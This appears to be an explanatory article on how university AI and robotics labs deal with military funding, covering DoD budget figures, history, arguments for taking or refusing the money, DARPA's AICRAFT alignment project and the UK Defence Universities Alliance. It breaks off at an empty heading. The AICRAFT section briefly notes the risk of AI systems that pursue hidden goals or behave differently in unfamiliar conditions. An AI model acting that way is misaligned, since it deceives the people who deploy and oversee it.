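# How academic AI and robotics labs handle the military uses of their work: framing, funding and publication

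## How military money reaches a university lab

University laboratories in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics develop methods that can be used in both civil and military machines, and defence agencies fund a large share of the work, above all in the United States. The largest funder is the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025. Academics disagree about whether to take the money, how to describe the military uses of what they build, and who should control publication. Much of the disagreement depends on which agency offers the money, on what terms, and how much of a department's research would stop without it.

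### An example: fast indoor flight without GPS

In December 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of DoD that pays for high-risk research, opened a programme named Fast Lightweight Autonomy. DARPA (2014) wanted a drone small enough to fit through an open window and able to fly at up to 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) through rooms, stairways and corridors, without a remote pilot or satellite positioning (GPS). At that speed, a drone whose camera picks out a wall ten metres ahead has half a second to turn. It must work out its position from images and motion sensors, map the obstacles and choose a path, all on a computer light enough to carry. Mark Micire, the DARPA manager in charge, said in New Atlas, a technology magazine, that light drones could already fly that fast but could not carry the sensors and computing to do so unaided in cluttered places.

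According to DroneLife, a trade news site, the three teams were Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); the University of Pennsylvania; and Scientific Systems Company with the drone maker AeroVironment. Draper had a $3.4 million contract and a weight limit of three kilograms. All three flew the same quadcopter, built on a commercial airframe from the Chinese consumer drone maker DJI.

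DARPA's call said both troops and civilian response teams might need to know what is inside an unstable building. A firefighter could send such a drone into a collapsed house to look for survivors, and a soldier could send it into an occupied one to look for gunmen. New Atlas also listed "engaging the enemy" among military uses of drones. A drone that needs neither a pilot's radio link nor GPS is hard to jam, so the same software would also work well on a small drone carrying explosives. These uses differ in the payload and in who launches the drone, but the navigation problem is nearly the same.

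Engineers and export-control lawyers would call this technology "dual use" because it has both civil and military uses. Life scientists usually use the term for research that can do good but could also do serious harm in the wrong hands, such as an experiment that reveals how a virus could spread more easily. Such harm can occur without any military involvement, as it would if a stalker used a self-flying drone to follow someone. Not every military use is a misuse, either. The local newsroom PublicSource found that Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh holds DoD awards worth about $5.4 million for autonomous delivery of trauma care on the battlefield, which few people would call harmful.

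### From funding call to renewal

The money comes from the defence budget, in which DoD sorts research into numbered categories. The 6 in each number stands for research and development, and the digit after it marks how close the work is to a finished system. Category 6.1, basic research, covers fundamental phenomena with no specific application in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, covers work towards meeting a recognised need. For example, a theorem about estimating position from noisy images would fit 6.1, while getting a three-kilogram quadcopter to estimate its position that way at 20 metres per second would fit 6.2 better. Higher categories cover technology development, prototypes and upgrades to systems already in service. University departments work mostly in 6.1 and 6.2.

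Four offices matter most to an American AI or robotics professor. DARPA runs programmes that last a few years, each with a stated technical goal and several competing or cooperating teams. Its programme managers usually serve three to five years, so a research area can gain or lose its sponsor quickly. The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research keep calls for proposals open on broad topics and tend to make smaller grants to single professors, often for about three years at a time. Some of their managers support the same field for decades.

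At any of these offices, the process begins with a public funding call, which DoD often terms a Broad Agency Announcement. The call sets out the topic, the criteria for choosing among proposals and, in DARPA's case, often numerical targets like the ones above. Because the calls are public, scholars can analyse them for signs that funders steer research. A professor who sees a fit will normally contact the programme manager before writing much, then submit a white paper, a summary of a few pages that gives the idea, the team and a rough cost. The manager replies by encouraging or discouraging a full proposal. The reply isn't binding, but it is rarely sensible to ignore a discouraging one.

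The full proposal contains a technical plan, a schedule, a list of deliverables and a detailed budget. Most of the budget typically goes on doctoral students, research staff and the university's overheads. The university submits the proposal because it, rather than the professor, is the legal party to the award. Government scientists review the proposal, sometimes with outside experts. The programme manager has more say over the outcome than an officer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civil funder of computer science, which relies more on reviews by outside academics.

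A military agency can fund a lab through a grant, which mostly leaves the researchers alone; a cooperative agreement, in which the agency's own scientists take part; or a contract, in which it buys a defined piece of work. The legal form of an award may not clearly indicate the kind of research it funds. Spaces4Learning's *Carnegie Mellon University and Army Research Lab Announce $72M Cooperative Agreement* (2019) described the work under that agreement as "fundamental research to develop robust operational solutions" for processing intelligence. In the United States, "fundamental research" is a legal term for research whose results are ordinarily published and which is therefore exempt from most security controls. The sponsor may still have a use in mind for it.

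Once work starts, the programme manager reads progress reports, brings the teams together and checks milestones. In the drone programme, DARPA (2016) reported the first flight data from the shared quadcopter a little over a year after the call. The first phase ended in 2017 with four days of obstacle courses in central Florida. DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017) describes how the drones slalomed through woodland, dodged obstacles in a hangar and returned to their starting point on their own. Between phases, a manager can drop a team or change the goals.

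When a DARPA programme ends, a lab that wants to keep its students must find another programme or agency. Labs funded by the service research offices more often seek renewal by sending a new white paper to the same manager. Past success seems to help in winning further grants. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, examined US government grants from 2017 to May 2023 and found that 61% of the recipients of AI grants had received more than one. That figure covers all agencies, civil and military, so it is only weak evidence about defence in particular. CSET also found that roughly a quarter of the grants from the Army, Navy and Air Force went to AI research, compared with about 9% for the government as a whole.

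### Departments and defence laboratories

Some universities also run laboratories that exist mainly to serve DoD, and these work very differently from departments. In a department, professors choose their own topics, doctoral students do much of the work, and publication is the normal outcome. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT has run since 1951 and which began with air defence, employs full-time staff, works to its sponsors' needs and does a great deal of classified research away from the campus. It is a federally funded research and development center, meaning that it is privately operated and wholly or largely financed by the federal government, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of NSF. Lincoln Laboratory spent more than $1 billion on research and development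 in fiscal 2025. MIT's campus spent $135 million of DoD money in fiscal 2024, by NCSES's count.

University research statistics include some military laboratories and omit others. Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute are left out because NCSES's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire* excludes centers of their type from the main survey of university research. The survey does count University Affiliated Research Centers, another class of long-term DoD partner. The largest is the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, and Duraisamy (2026), in *Research Funding @ US Universities*, flags its inclusion as a distortion in university rankings. Penn State, which has a similar laboratory, reported that DoD money across the whole university rose by $43.8 million in fiscal 2025–26, while support for that laboratory, mostly from DoD, rose by $48.2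 million (Penn State 2026). The university's ordinary departments may therefore have seen none of the increase.

### How much money

DoD made half of all federal R&D commitments in fiscal 2024, $97.9 billion out of $194.2 billion, according to NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*. The preliminary figure for 2025 is slightly lower, $93.4 billion out of $194.1 billion. Little of this money goes to universities. NCSES reports that DoD committed $5.1 billion to them for science and engineering in fiscal 2024, making it their third-largest federal supporter after the health department and NSF.

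Universities report a higher total, partly because they include money that reaches them through other organisations. The main source is NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey 2024*, published in December 2025. Universities spent $10.2 billion of DoD money in fiscal 2024, up from $5.0 billion in 2013 before adjusting for inflation; the earlier figure comes from NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures, by federal agency*. The money is spread unevenly across subjects. The figures below come from NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

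| Field, fiscal 2024 | DoD money ($ million) | All federal money ($ million) | DoD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 10,174 | 64,640 | 16% |
| Life sciences | 1,851 | 36,574 | 5% |
| Computer and information sciences | 1,151 | 2,597 | 44% |
| All engineering | 5,450 | 12,185 | 45% |
| Mechanical engineering | 874 | 1,754 | 50% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,939 | 3,231 | 60% |
| Aerospace engineering | 1,064 | 1,580 | 67% |

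Robotics has no separate row and is spread across computer science and several kinds of engineering. In computer science, DoD is a bigger federal funder than NSF, which supplied $910 million. Universities also get money from companies, charities and their own budgets. Including these sources, as NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures* does, lowers DoD's share to about 29% in computer science and 28% in engineering.

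Johns Hopkins, which accounts for $292 million of the federal computer science money according to NCSES, inflates these shares. But even if DoD had paid all of that money, its share at all other universities combined would still be 37%.

Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the largest robotics programmes in the world, is the usual example of a university that depends on military money. In fiscal 2022 it received nearly $200 million from DoD, about 43% of its research spending, according to university figures reported by PublicSource. In the NCSES survey for fiscal 2024, DoD's share was only 21%, or $107 million out of $505 million. The difference is mostly the Software Engineering Institute, which DoD sponsors and the survey leaves out. The institute's revenue that year was $148.8 million, according to the university's accounts in *From Investment to Impact* (2025). Adding that to both DoD's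 funding and the total brings DoD's share to about 39%, or 42% if the survey also leaves out a DoD-backed institute for manufacturing robotics. So the 2022 figure still roughly holds for the university as a whole, but DoD pays for closer to a fifth of the research in its ordinary departments.

Headlines about "AI contracts" are a poor guide to how much military money reaches a lab, because they often give the most that an agency might spend. In June 2025 Carnegie Mellon won a contract to run the Software Engineering Institute with a maximum value of $1.5 billion. ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D* noted further down that the Air Force committed $416,000 at signing. By January 2026 orders under the contract totaled about $28 million, according to the contract database Federal Compass, which is less than 2% of the maximum.

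The biggest sums also go to companies. In July 2025 DoD announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $102 billion for drones and other next-generation technology, according to Michael O'Hanlon's *The FY 2027 Defense Budget* (Brookings, 2026). The request is ten times what DoD spends on university research in all subjects, and it is mainly for equipment and industry.

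### Origins, and other countries

The US military has funded AI research since the first AI laboratories. *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) calls the federal government already "the unrivaled patron of American science" when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Federal research commitments then more than tripled in real terms by 1964. DoD founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958. From 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ran its computing office and gave large, loosely defined grants to a few groups he trusted. MIT received about $2.2 million in 1963 for Project MAC, which included the AI group of Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. McCarthy's new laboratory at Stanford and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group at what became Carnegie Mellon also came to rely on ARPA. No civil agency spent on AI at that scale.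 Congress tightened the terms in 1969 with the Mansfield Amendment, which required DoD-funded research to relate directly to a military function.

Other countries handle military funding of universities differently. In Europe, civil ministries and research councils pay for most academic AI. The European Union's research programme for 2021–27, Horizon Europe, is limited to civil applications, and a separate European Defence Fund covers military work, though the European Commission proposed in 2025 to loosen that division in the next programme. Many German universities have civil clauses, which are commitments to do only non-military research. In Japan, the Science Council, which represents the country's scientists, declared its opposition to military research in 1950 and 1967. The defence ministry did not begin offering universities grants until 2015, and the Council reaffirmed its position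 in 2017. China, by contrast, encourages civilian universities to share work with the armed forces under its policy of "military-civil fusion". Its industry ministry, which oversees the defence industry, also supervises seven universities with long-standing defence ties, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

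## The case for taking defence funding

Academics who accept defence money usually justify it in one of two ways. Some say the work is basic research, not military work, that anyone can read and use the results, and that somebody would do it whoever paid. Others say that military work is legitimate, or even a duty, because democracies need to defend themselves. People often use the two arguments together, although the first depends on the research being distant from any weapon and the second on the weapon being worth having.

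### The claim that the work is not military

The modern idea of basic research owes much to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the US government's wartime research office. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a July 1945 report to President Truman, Bush wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". It adds to general knowledge, which engineers later use for purposes the scientist may not have foreseen. On this view, if a company uses a mathematician's theorem about noisy images in a missile, the company is responsible for the missile and the mathematician only for the theorem. DoD's definition of basic research (category 6.1) is close to Bush's.

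Bush's report presented such research as a source of better weapons as well as new medicines and jobs, and he wanted the civilian foundation he proposed to have a division for national defence. He argued for leaving scientists alone because he thought free inquiry would best serve the country, including its military needs.

Researchers who defend their grants this way today usually add that they publish everything, so a hospital or a car maker can use their methods as easily as DoD can, and the grant gives DoD no special claim to them. They also say that NSF or a company would fund the work if DoD did not, so taking the money changes little except who pays.

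The best-known example is the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. ARPA paid for it so that researchers could use one another's computers, and it linked its first two sites in October 1969. Lauren Weinstein, who worked on it at the University of California, Los Angeles, defended that work during the 2018 protests by technology workers against military contracts. In *Why Internet Tech Employees Are Rebelling Against Military Contracts*, Weinstein wrote that the military had paid for the work, but that it "was research, not a battlefield system". Weinstein had also decided never to work on lethal systems, so the distinction ruled out some jobs too. The network later came to serve military uses. A defence communications agency took over its operation in 1975, and in 1983 DoD split off a separate network for its own traffic.

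Early deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a second example. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped to popularise it, has said that DARPA funded his early work on it. Deep learning is now used to read medical scans, translate speech and find military targets. But civil money also supported the field when it was unfashionable. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research backed a group around Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, whose results were at least as important. This makes it more plausible that deep learning would have arrived without DARPA, which weakens the claim that the world owes it to DARPA. Defenders of military funding sometimes argue both that the research would have happened anyway and that the world owes it to the military, but these can't both be true of the same project.

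The argument that military money made a difference is stronger for the ARPANET, because no civil agency matched ARPA's spending. However, civil laboratories in Britain and France built smaller networks of the same kind within a few years.

DARPA's driverless-vehicle races are good evidence that military programmes can produce useful civil technology, but they do not support the claim that the research was non-military. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, but no vehicle got past eight miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won $2 million. Thrun went on to start Google's self-driving project, which became the taxi company Waymo. DARPA held the races to help meet a goal Congress had set in 2000, that a third of the armed forces' ground combat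 vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Analyses of DoD's funding calls have also found military aims in some that carry the label "basic".

### The claim that military work is right

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ng (2022) gave a different defence in *Does AI Have a Role in Warfare?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter. He said he had rarely spoken about military AI because he did not want to help it spread, and he sympathised with colleagues who wanted nothing to do with it. But he pointed out that Russian drones contained American and European parts, and he thought export controls had little chance of keeping AI from people who would use it to do harm. He concluded that there was little choice but to make sure "the forces of democracy and civil liberties" had the tools to protect themselves.

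Ng thought military AI needed more than official principles. A weapon might formally require a person to approve each strike, but give that person so little information and time that they approve everything. Ng compared this to website pop-ups that get people to accept cookies. He wanted audits, civilian oversight and named people accountable for each decision, as with nuclear weapons.

The claim that adversaries will build autonomous weapons regardless is plausible, given China's policy of military-civil fusion, but it is harder to use it to justify a particular grant. Even if a rival's drone swarm is a good reason for a country to have a counter to it, the professor still needs to show that the lab's project would help and that a defence company couldn't do the work equally well.

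Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He argued that even imperfect robots would reduce civilian deaths if they broke the law less often than people in the same situation.

Arkin gives several reasons to expect this. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It has no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. It also doesn't have to share the human habit of forcing new information to fit existing beliefs. Arkin's example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but crew members reported that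 it was descending towards them.

Arkin took his evidence on soldiers from a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 60% of the marines and 45% of the soldiers did not say yes.

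Arkin's group also designed software to build in the restraint. His 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes an "ethical governor" placed between a robot's control system and its weapon. When the control system signals to fire, the governor checks the proposed shot against rules taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders. It allows the shot only if no rule forbids it, at least one rule requires it, and the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military value of the target.

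The governor can enforce a rule against shooting the wounded only if the robot can tell that a person is wounded. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin listed this among the unsolved problems, called his own results "baby-steps" and said he had tested the prototype only in simulation. He expected robots to do better than soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily".

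So Arkin had data on how soldiers behave but none on how armed robots behave. The survey was also mostly about abuse and covering it up. A machine without anger would probably avoid much of that, but it could still kill a family in a car that it mistook for a military vehicle. Whether it would do so less often than a soldier depends on its perception, which the survey did not measure.

Arkin's policy conclusions are more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. He argued that if robots proved better at sparing civilians, there might be a moral duty to use them. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, but called an outright ban premature and probably unenforceable. In *Counterpoint*, an article in a computing magazine, he limited the weapons to narrow missions such as clearing rooms or guarding a demilitarised zone. The philosopher Robert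 Sparrow reviewed the dispute in *Robots and Respect* (2016) and conceded that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than opponents often say, but he still thought it strong enough to justify prohibiting them.

More recent academic defenders of military work sound less reluctant than Ng did. At the launch of a British alliance between universities and the armed forces in July 2026, Duncan Ivison, vice-chancellor of the University of Manchester, said that helping society respond to its challenges now meant working with government and industry to strengthen national security. His remarks were reprinted in the Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK* (2026). Two months later Tom Smith went further in *Britain's Defence Industrial Strategy Has a University-Shaped Gap*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute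 (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He criticised the government for treating universities only as suppliers of graduates and research, when they "must become part of the machinery itself".

### Why the two arguments conflict

Openness supports the first argument but is a problem for the second, because the army that the research is supposed to help deter can also use a published method. Ng came close to this point when he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find open-source software from AI researchers in Russian drones. A professor who wants to give democracies an advantage has some reason to withhold results, but then the work is no longer open. Countries with more engineers, better chips and closer contact with the lab may get more out of a published paper than their rivals do, which partly solves the problem. But that answer relies on a claim about who benefits militarily, which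 the first argument was meant to avoid.

Arkin's research can save civilians only if an army puts it into a weapon, so he also could not defend it by saying that other people are responsible for its applications. He has been open about his funding. His 2013 essay credits the Army Research Office, and his slides *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, for a 2014 defence-industry conference, list earlier money from DARPA, the Army and the Navy.

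The two arguments also lead to different decisions. Suppose a programme manager offers to extend a navigation grant if the lab will adapt its software to an Army drone and keep some of the results private. Someone who relied on the first argument should turn the extension down, because the work would no longer be basic and open. Someone who relied on the second should be inclined to accept, provided the Army is likely to use the drone well. The duty to defend democracies justifies a grant only as long as the government uses the results for defence and within the law, so a professor who accepted a grant because of the war in Ukraine might have to reconsider during a different war. The basic-research argument doesn't depend on the government's conduct in this way.

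A researcher can consistently use the first argument for a theorem and the second for a prototype. Bush's position that basic research serves the country in many ways over the long run, including defence, is also consistent. But anyone who takes that position can no longer claim that the work isn't military, and needs the second argument to justify the military part.

### AICRAFT: DARPA money for alignment research

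Both arguments came up in early 2026 in a dispute among researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. AE Studio, an American software company, announced AICRAFT, a small exploratory project funded by DARPA. The company would choose six researchers and lend each a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea. Each researcher would put in about four hours and receive a $1,000 stipend. DARPA might extend the most promising pilots by three months. University researchers could apply if they were free to sign a subcontract.

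AE Studio presented the military connection as an advantage. Armed forces can't safely field a system that pursues hidden goals or behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions, so the company expected them to create more demand for alignment research than charities could.

The announcement appeared on a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. One reader, who strongly opposes war, objected that armed forces are the worst possible users of AI because they want it to be dangerous, so aligning a system with an army's wishes only produces a better weapon. The reader wanted AI to have firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law, and also thought the timing was bad, given what the United States was doing in Iran and Venezuela.

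One defender made the first argument, replying that the project was in category 6.1, like the basic research that NSF pays for, and had no application in view. That fits poorly with the announcement, in which AE Studio had named DARPA's goal of military-grade AI as a reason to take part.

Another defender used the second argument. The department will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, so if they refuse, it will build them with less skilled people and the systems will be less safe. This defender accused the objector of caring more about clean hands than about results, and dismissed the wish for AI with moral principles as no technical proposal at all. (Arkin has spent years trying to turn roughly that wish into one, at least for the laws of war.)

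The second reply is better, but it depends on what alignment research does for an army. If it mainly prevents accidents with systems that the army would field anyway, refusing does harm. If the army has not fielded them because they are unreliable, making them reliable brings more of them into use. Both effects are likely to some degree, and six two-week pilots are too few to show which is larger. Readers also asked who would own the resulting code and what it would take to publish the results. The answers affect whether the work would be open in the sense the first argument requires.

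### The UK Defence Universities Alliance

The British government has now asked whole universities, not only individual researchers, to affirm military work publicly. The Ministry of Defence's *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) cites a "new era of threat" that calls for an effort by the whole of society. The ministry invited applications in April 2026 and planned for up to 20 founding members. The defence minister Luke Pollard named 35 on 13 July, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities join new UK ‘defence alliance’ to boost research* (2026). The Henry Royce Institute lists the members, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Manchester and University College London (UCL), and reports almost 100 applicants.

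A university may be absent from the Defence Universities Alliance because it was rejected, rather than because it refused to join. Carrillo (2026), in *Imperial was rejected from the Defence Universities Alliance. We don’t know why*, reported that Imperial College London had applied and been rejected.

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026), which member universities sign, commits them to "actively growing research and development activity and capacity" in fields relevant to defence. They must meet a government standard for protecting research from hostile states. They must also publicise their defence work and the importance of supporting national security, let arms companies and the armed forces attend careers events, and promote defence careers within a "balanced portfolio" of impartial advice. These duties fall on universities, and the charter doesn't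 oblige any individual academic to do defence research.

In return the ministry offers a say in its research policy, contacts in industry and better access to officials, but no money. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says members might later get exclusive or favoured funding and can leave at any time without penalty. According to the charter, the ministry is also working with UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of civil research, to make the funder's grants do more to support defence aims. This may matter more to AI and robotics labs than the rest of the charter, because those grants also go to universities outside the alliance.

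Campaigners objected to the Defence Universities Alliance before its members were known. In a May 2026 statement, *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance*, the Stop the War Coalition said the alliance would draw research away from social, environmental and humanitarian problems, make universities dependent on military money and push students towards arms companies. It asked university senates to hold open votes on joining. Quakers in Britain and the Campaign Against Arms Trade endorsed the statement.

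The first charge goes beyond the charter's wording, which doesn't tell universities to cut anything. But the charter comes with no new money, so a university that keeps its promise to grow defence research must either win more defence contracts or move existing staff and funds. In its answers to applicants, the ministry says the aim is to "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security". The opponents also have a fair point about academic freedom, because the charter mentions it only when requiring members to resist *foreign* interference and doesn't protect it from pressure by the ministry.

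Meghan Udale, a doctoral researcher at Newcastle University who supports the alliance, thinks closer ties could strengthen defence and help graduates find work. But in RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?* (2026), Udale warns that large contractors could end up with the ideas and graduates that public money had paid for. Udale also wants a transparent ethics review.

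University leaders have mostly avoided both of the arguments above. *UCL joins Defence Universities Alliance despite backlash* (Musgrove, 2026) quotes UCL's provost, Michael Spence, who appealed to academic freedom, saying that researchers who want to work on security should have the same opportunities as anyone else. That is a reason to let people do the work, but it doesn't explain why the university should promise to expand it. The vice-provost's office told student representatives by email that the application only described what UCL already did, and so committed it to nothing new. This is hard to reconcile with the charter's promise of growth, although the ministry has little means of enforcing that promise beyond ending a university's membership. At Cardiff University, the pro-vice-chancellor Roger Whitaker described joining as a way to apply research to "society's most pressing challenges",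 whereas the government spoke of "battlefield advantage" in its launch announcement.

Staff unions at several universities have opposed membership of the UK defence alliance. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* that union branches at Cardiff and Swansea, the two Welsh members, had passed motions against it. Swansea joined anyway, and Peters (2026) reported in *Swansea University used to promise not to push arms industry jobs* that it had dropped an earlier pledge not to market arms-industry jobs to students.

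## The case for refusing defence funding

Academics who refuse all defence funding give four main reasons. Taking it would make them partly responsible for what an army does with their work. Depending on it would slowly change their judgement. Refusing it shows younger colleagues that another kind of career is possible. Every grant also helps to make the military seem a normal part of university life. Critics usually reply that someone else will do the work anyway. This seriously weakens the argument about responsibility but matters less for the other three.

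### Responsibility for harm

During the Second World War the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government's wartime research committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply in January 1947.

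In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect American ones. He did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

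That description fits a nuclear missile aimed at a city, but not every later missile. *Make Robots Not War*, a Village Voice article from the time of the Iraq war, suggested that precise guidance had greatly reduced civilian casualties compared with earlier bombing campaigns.

Wiener withheld information rather than turning down a grant. Most later researchers who refuse defence funding are less strict, because they publish their work, which armies can then read. But even Wiener admitted that the company could get his paper elsewhere with enough effort, and that his refusal was only a formal protest. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in an American Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that critics with lower moral standards had the better logic.

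How easily someone else can take over from a lab that refuses depends on the work. Plenty of labs could adapt a standard navigation program to a new drone, but few could invent a new method. Enough people also seem willing to do defence work. CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry and found that 38% felt positive about working on DoD-funded projects, while fewer than a quarter felt negative. Academics may feel differently.

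The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the problem in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results count, George should accept. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. Researchers who agree with him can refuse to work on a weapon even if they accept that it will be built anyway. Those who care only about results have to show that refusing delays the weapon, makes it more expensive or persuades other people.

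Some critics go further and say that scrupulous people who refuse leave the field to those who will do more harm. Wiener conceded much of this a year later in his book *Cybernetics*, in a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948). He wrote that scientists couldn't suppress the new technology, and that trying would only hand it to the most irresponsible engineers. He advised them to explain to the public where the work was heading and to keep their own research in fields far from war, such as physiology.

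Borenstein (1989), a pacifist computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, drew the opposite conclusion. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, he recalled telling an officer that some of his ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that this was a reason to come, because the military wanted to know about any dangers. This is a good argument for sending critics to advisory meetings, but a much weaker one for taking a research grant, because a professor who writes navigation software for a drone usually has no say in what the army later attaches to it.

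Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, discussed ARPA's speech recognition programme in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The Navy hoped to control ships by voice, and he feared that the technology would make it easier for governments to listen in on telephone calls. He regarded the programme as a step towards an automated battlefield and saw no reason to advise his students to work on it. In his mid-1980s essay *Not Without Us*, he argued that nobody could develop modern weapons without the willing, even enthusiastic, help of computer professionals.

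On this view, a whole profession cannot be replaced, even though any one programmer can. This answers the objection that someone else will do the work, but only if many people refuse together, which is one reason refusers organise pledges and campaign for university bans.

### Kuipers and refusal as testimony

The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers is the best-known person to have built a career in AI without defence money. He was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker in 1975. His MIT doctorate, finished in 1977 under Marvin Minsky, was about cognitive maps, the mental representations people use to find their way around. He wanted to give a computer something similar.

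DARPA paid for a year of Benjamin Kuipers's research. During that year, according to the University of Michigan's summary of his essay *Why don't I take military funding?*, he discovered that the main interest in his maps came from military agencies that hoped to build intelligent cruise missiles. He did not want his life's work to contribute to war, and has refused military funding ever since.

The refusal did not stop cruise missiles, which the United States deployed in the early 1980s with other guidance methods, but it changed what Kuipers worked on. He turned to AI in medicine, and with Jerome Kassirer, an expert on kidney disease, he studied transcripts of doctors reasoning about patients. The doctors tended to think in rough terms, such as a pressure that was high and rising, rather than exact numbers. From this he developed QSIM, a program that takes a similarly rough description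 of a system and works out all the ways it might behave. Two papers from this work were among the 25 most cited in the first fifty volumes of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

Kuipers returned to cognitive maps in the late 1980s, this time for robots. His University of Texas group's papers acknowledge funding from the National Science Foundation, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and a Texas state research fund. So a robotics lab could run on civilian funding, though Kuipers had spent about a decade away from the subject of his doctorate and had to do without one of the field's largest funders. He chaired his department, later moved to Michigan, and supervised 37 doctoral students across the two universities, according to *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile of him in his old college's magazine.

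Kuipers also refuses money for harmless military projects. He accepts that military agencies fund "virtuous research", but he told Trinity News, a Dublin student newspaper, that his refusal is a testimony, which has to be "clear and visible" to be useful. Quakers use "testimony" to mean a belief that people show in how they live. If Kuipers took money for battlefield medicine but not for missiles, an observer could hardly tell him from a colleague who simply picks projects carefully. He wants to show other computer scientists that they can succeed without military money, and he doesn't condemn those who take it.

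Such a clear rule excludes some very good work. Horgan, in *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, gives the example of Gene Sharp, a political scientist who used a 1968 DARPA grant to write about nonviolent resistance. Sharp's books later reportedly inspired movements that brought down governments in Serbia, Tunisia and elsewhere. Under Kuipers's rule, Sharp would have had to find another funder. A refusal also has little value as a signal if nobody notices it, so the argument is stronger for a prominent professor than for an unknown one.

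Critics of refusal often say that only people with tenure can refuse without endangering their careers. Kuipers decided to refuse before he had a permanent job. His case shows that an early-career researcher can refuse and do well, but not how often this happens, because researchers who refused and then had to leave the field usually aren't profiled.

What researchers give up by refusing defence funding also depends on the period and the subject. Beers (1987) reported in *The Divided Mind*, an article about AI researchers in Silicon Valley, that military agencies were spending about $170 million a year on AI when NSF had about $6 million for it. Bryson (2016) wrote in *Why I took military funding* that in 2000–2002 the United States was funding only battlefield robotics in Bryson's area of AI. Bryson took a job in England largely for that reason but, as the title shows, did not refuse military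 funding permanently. Today refusing is more practical in computer science, where NSF is also a large funder, than in aerospace engineering, which depends far more on DoD.

Professors also make this choice for their students, who may lose a salary if the lab turns down a grant. But a student whose supervisor has only military money has little chance to refuse it.

### What a grant does to its holder

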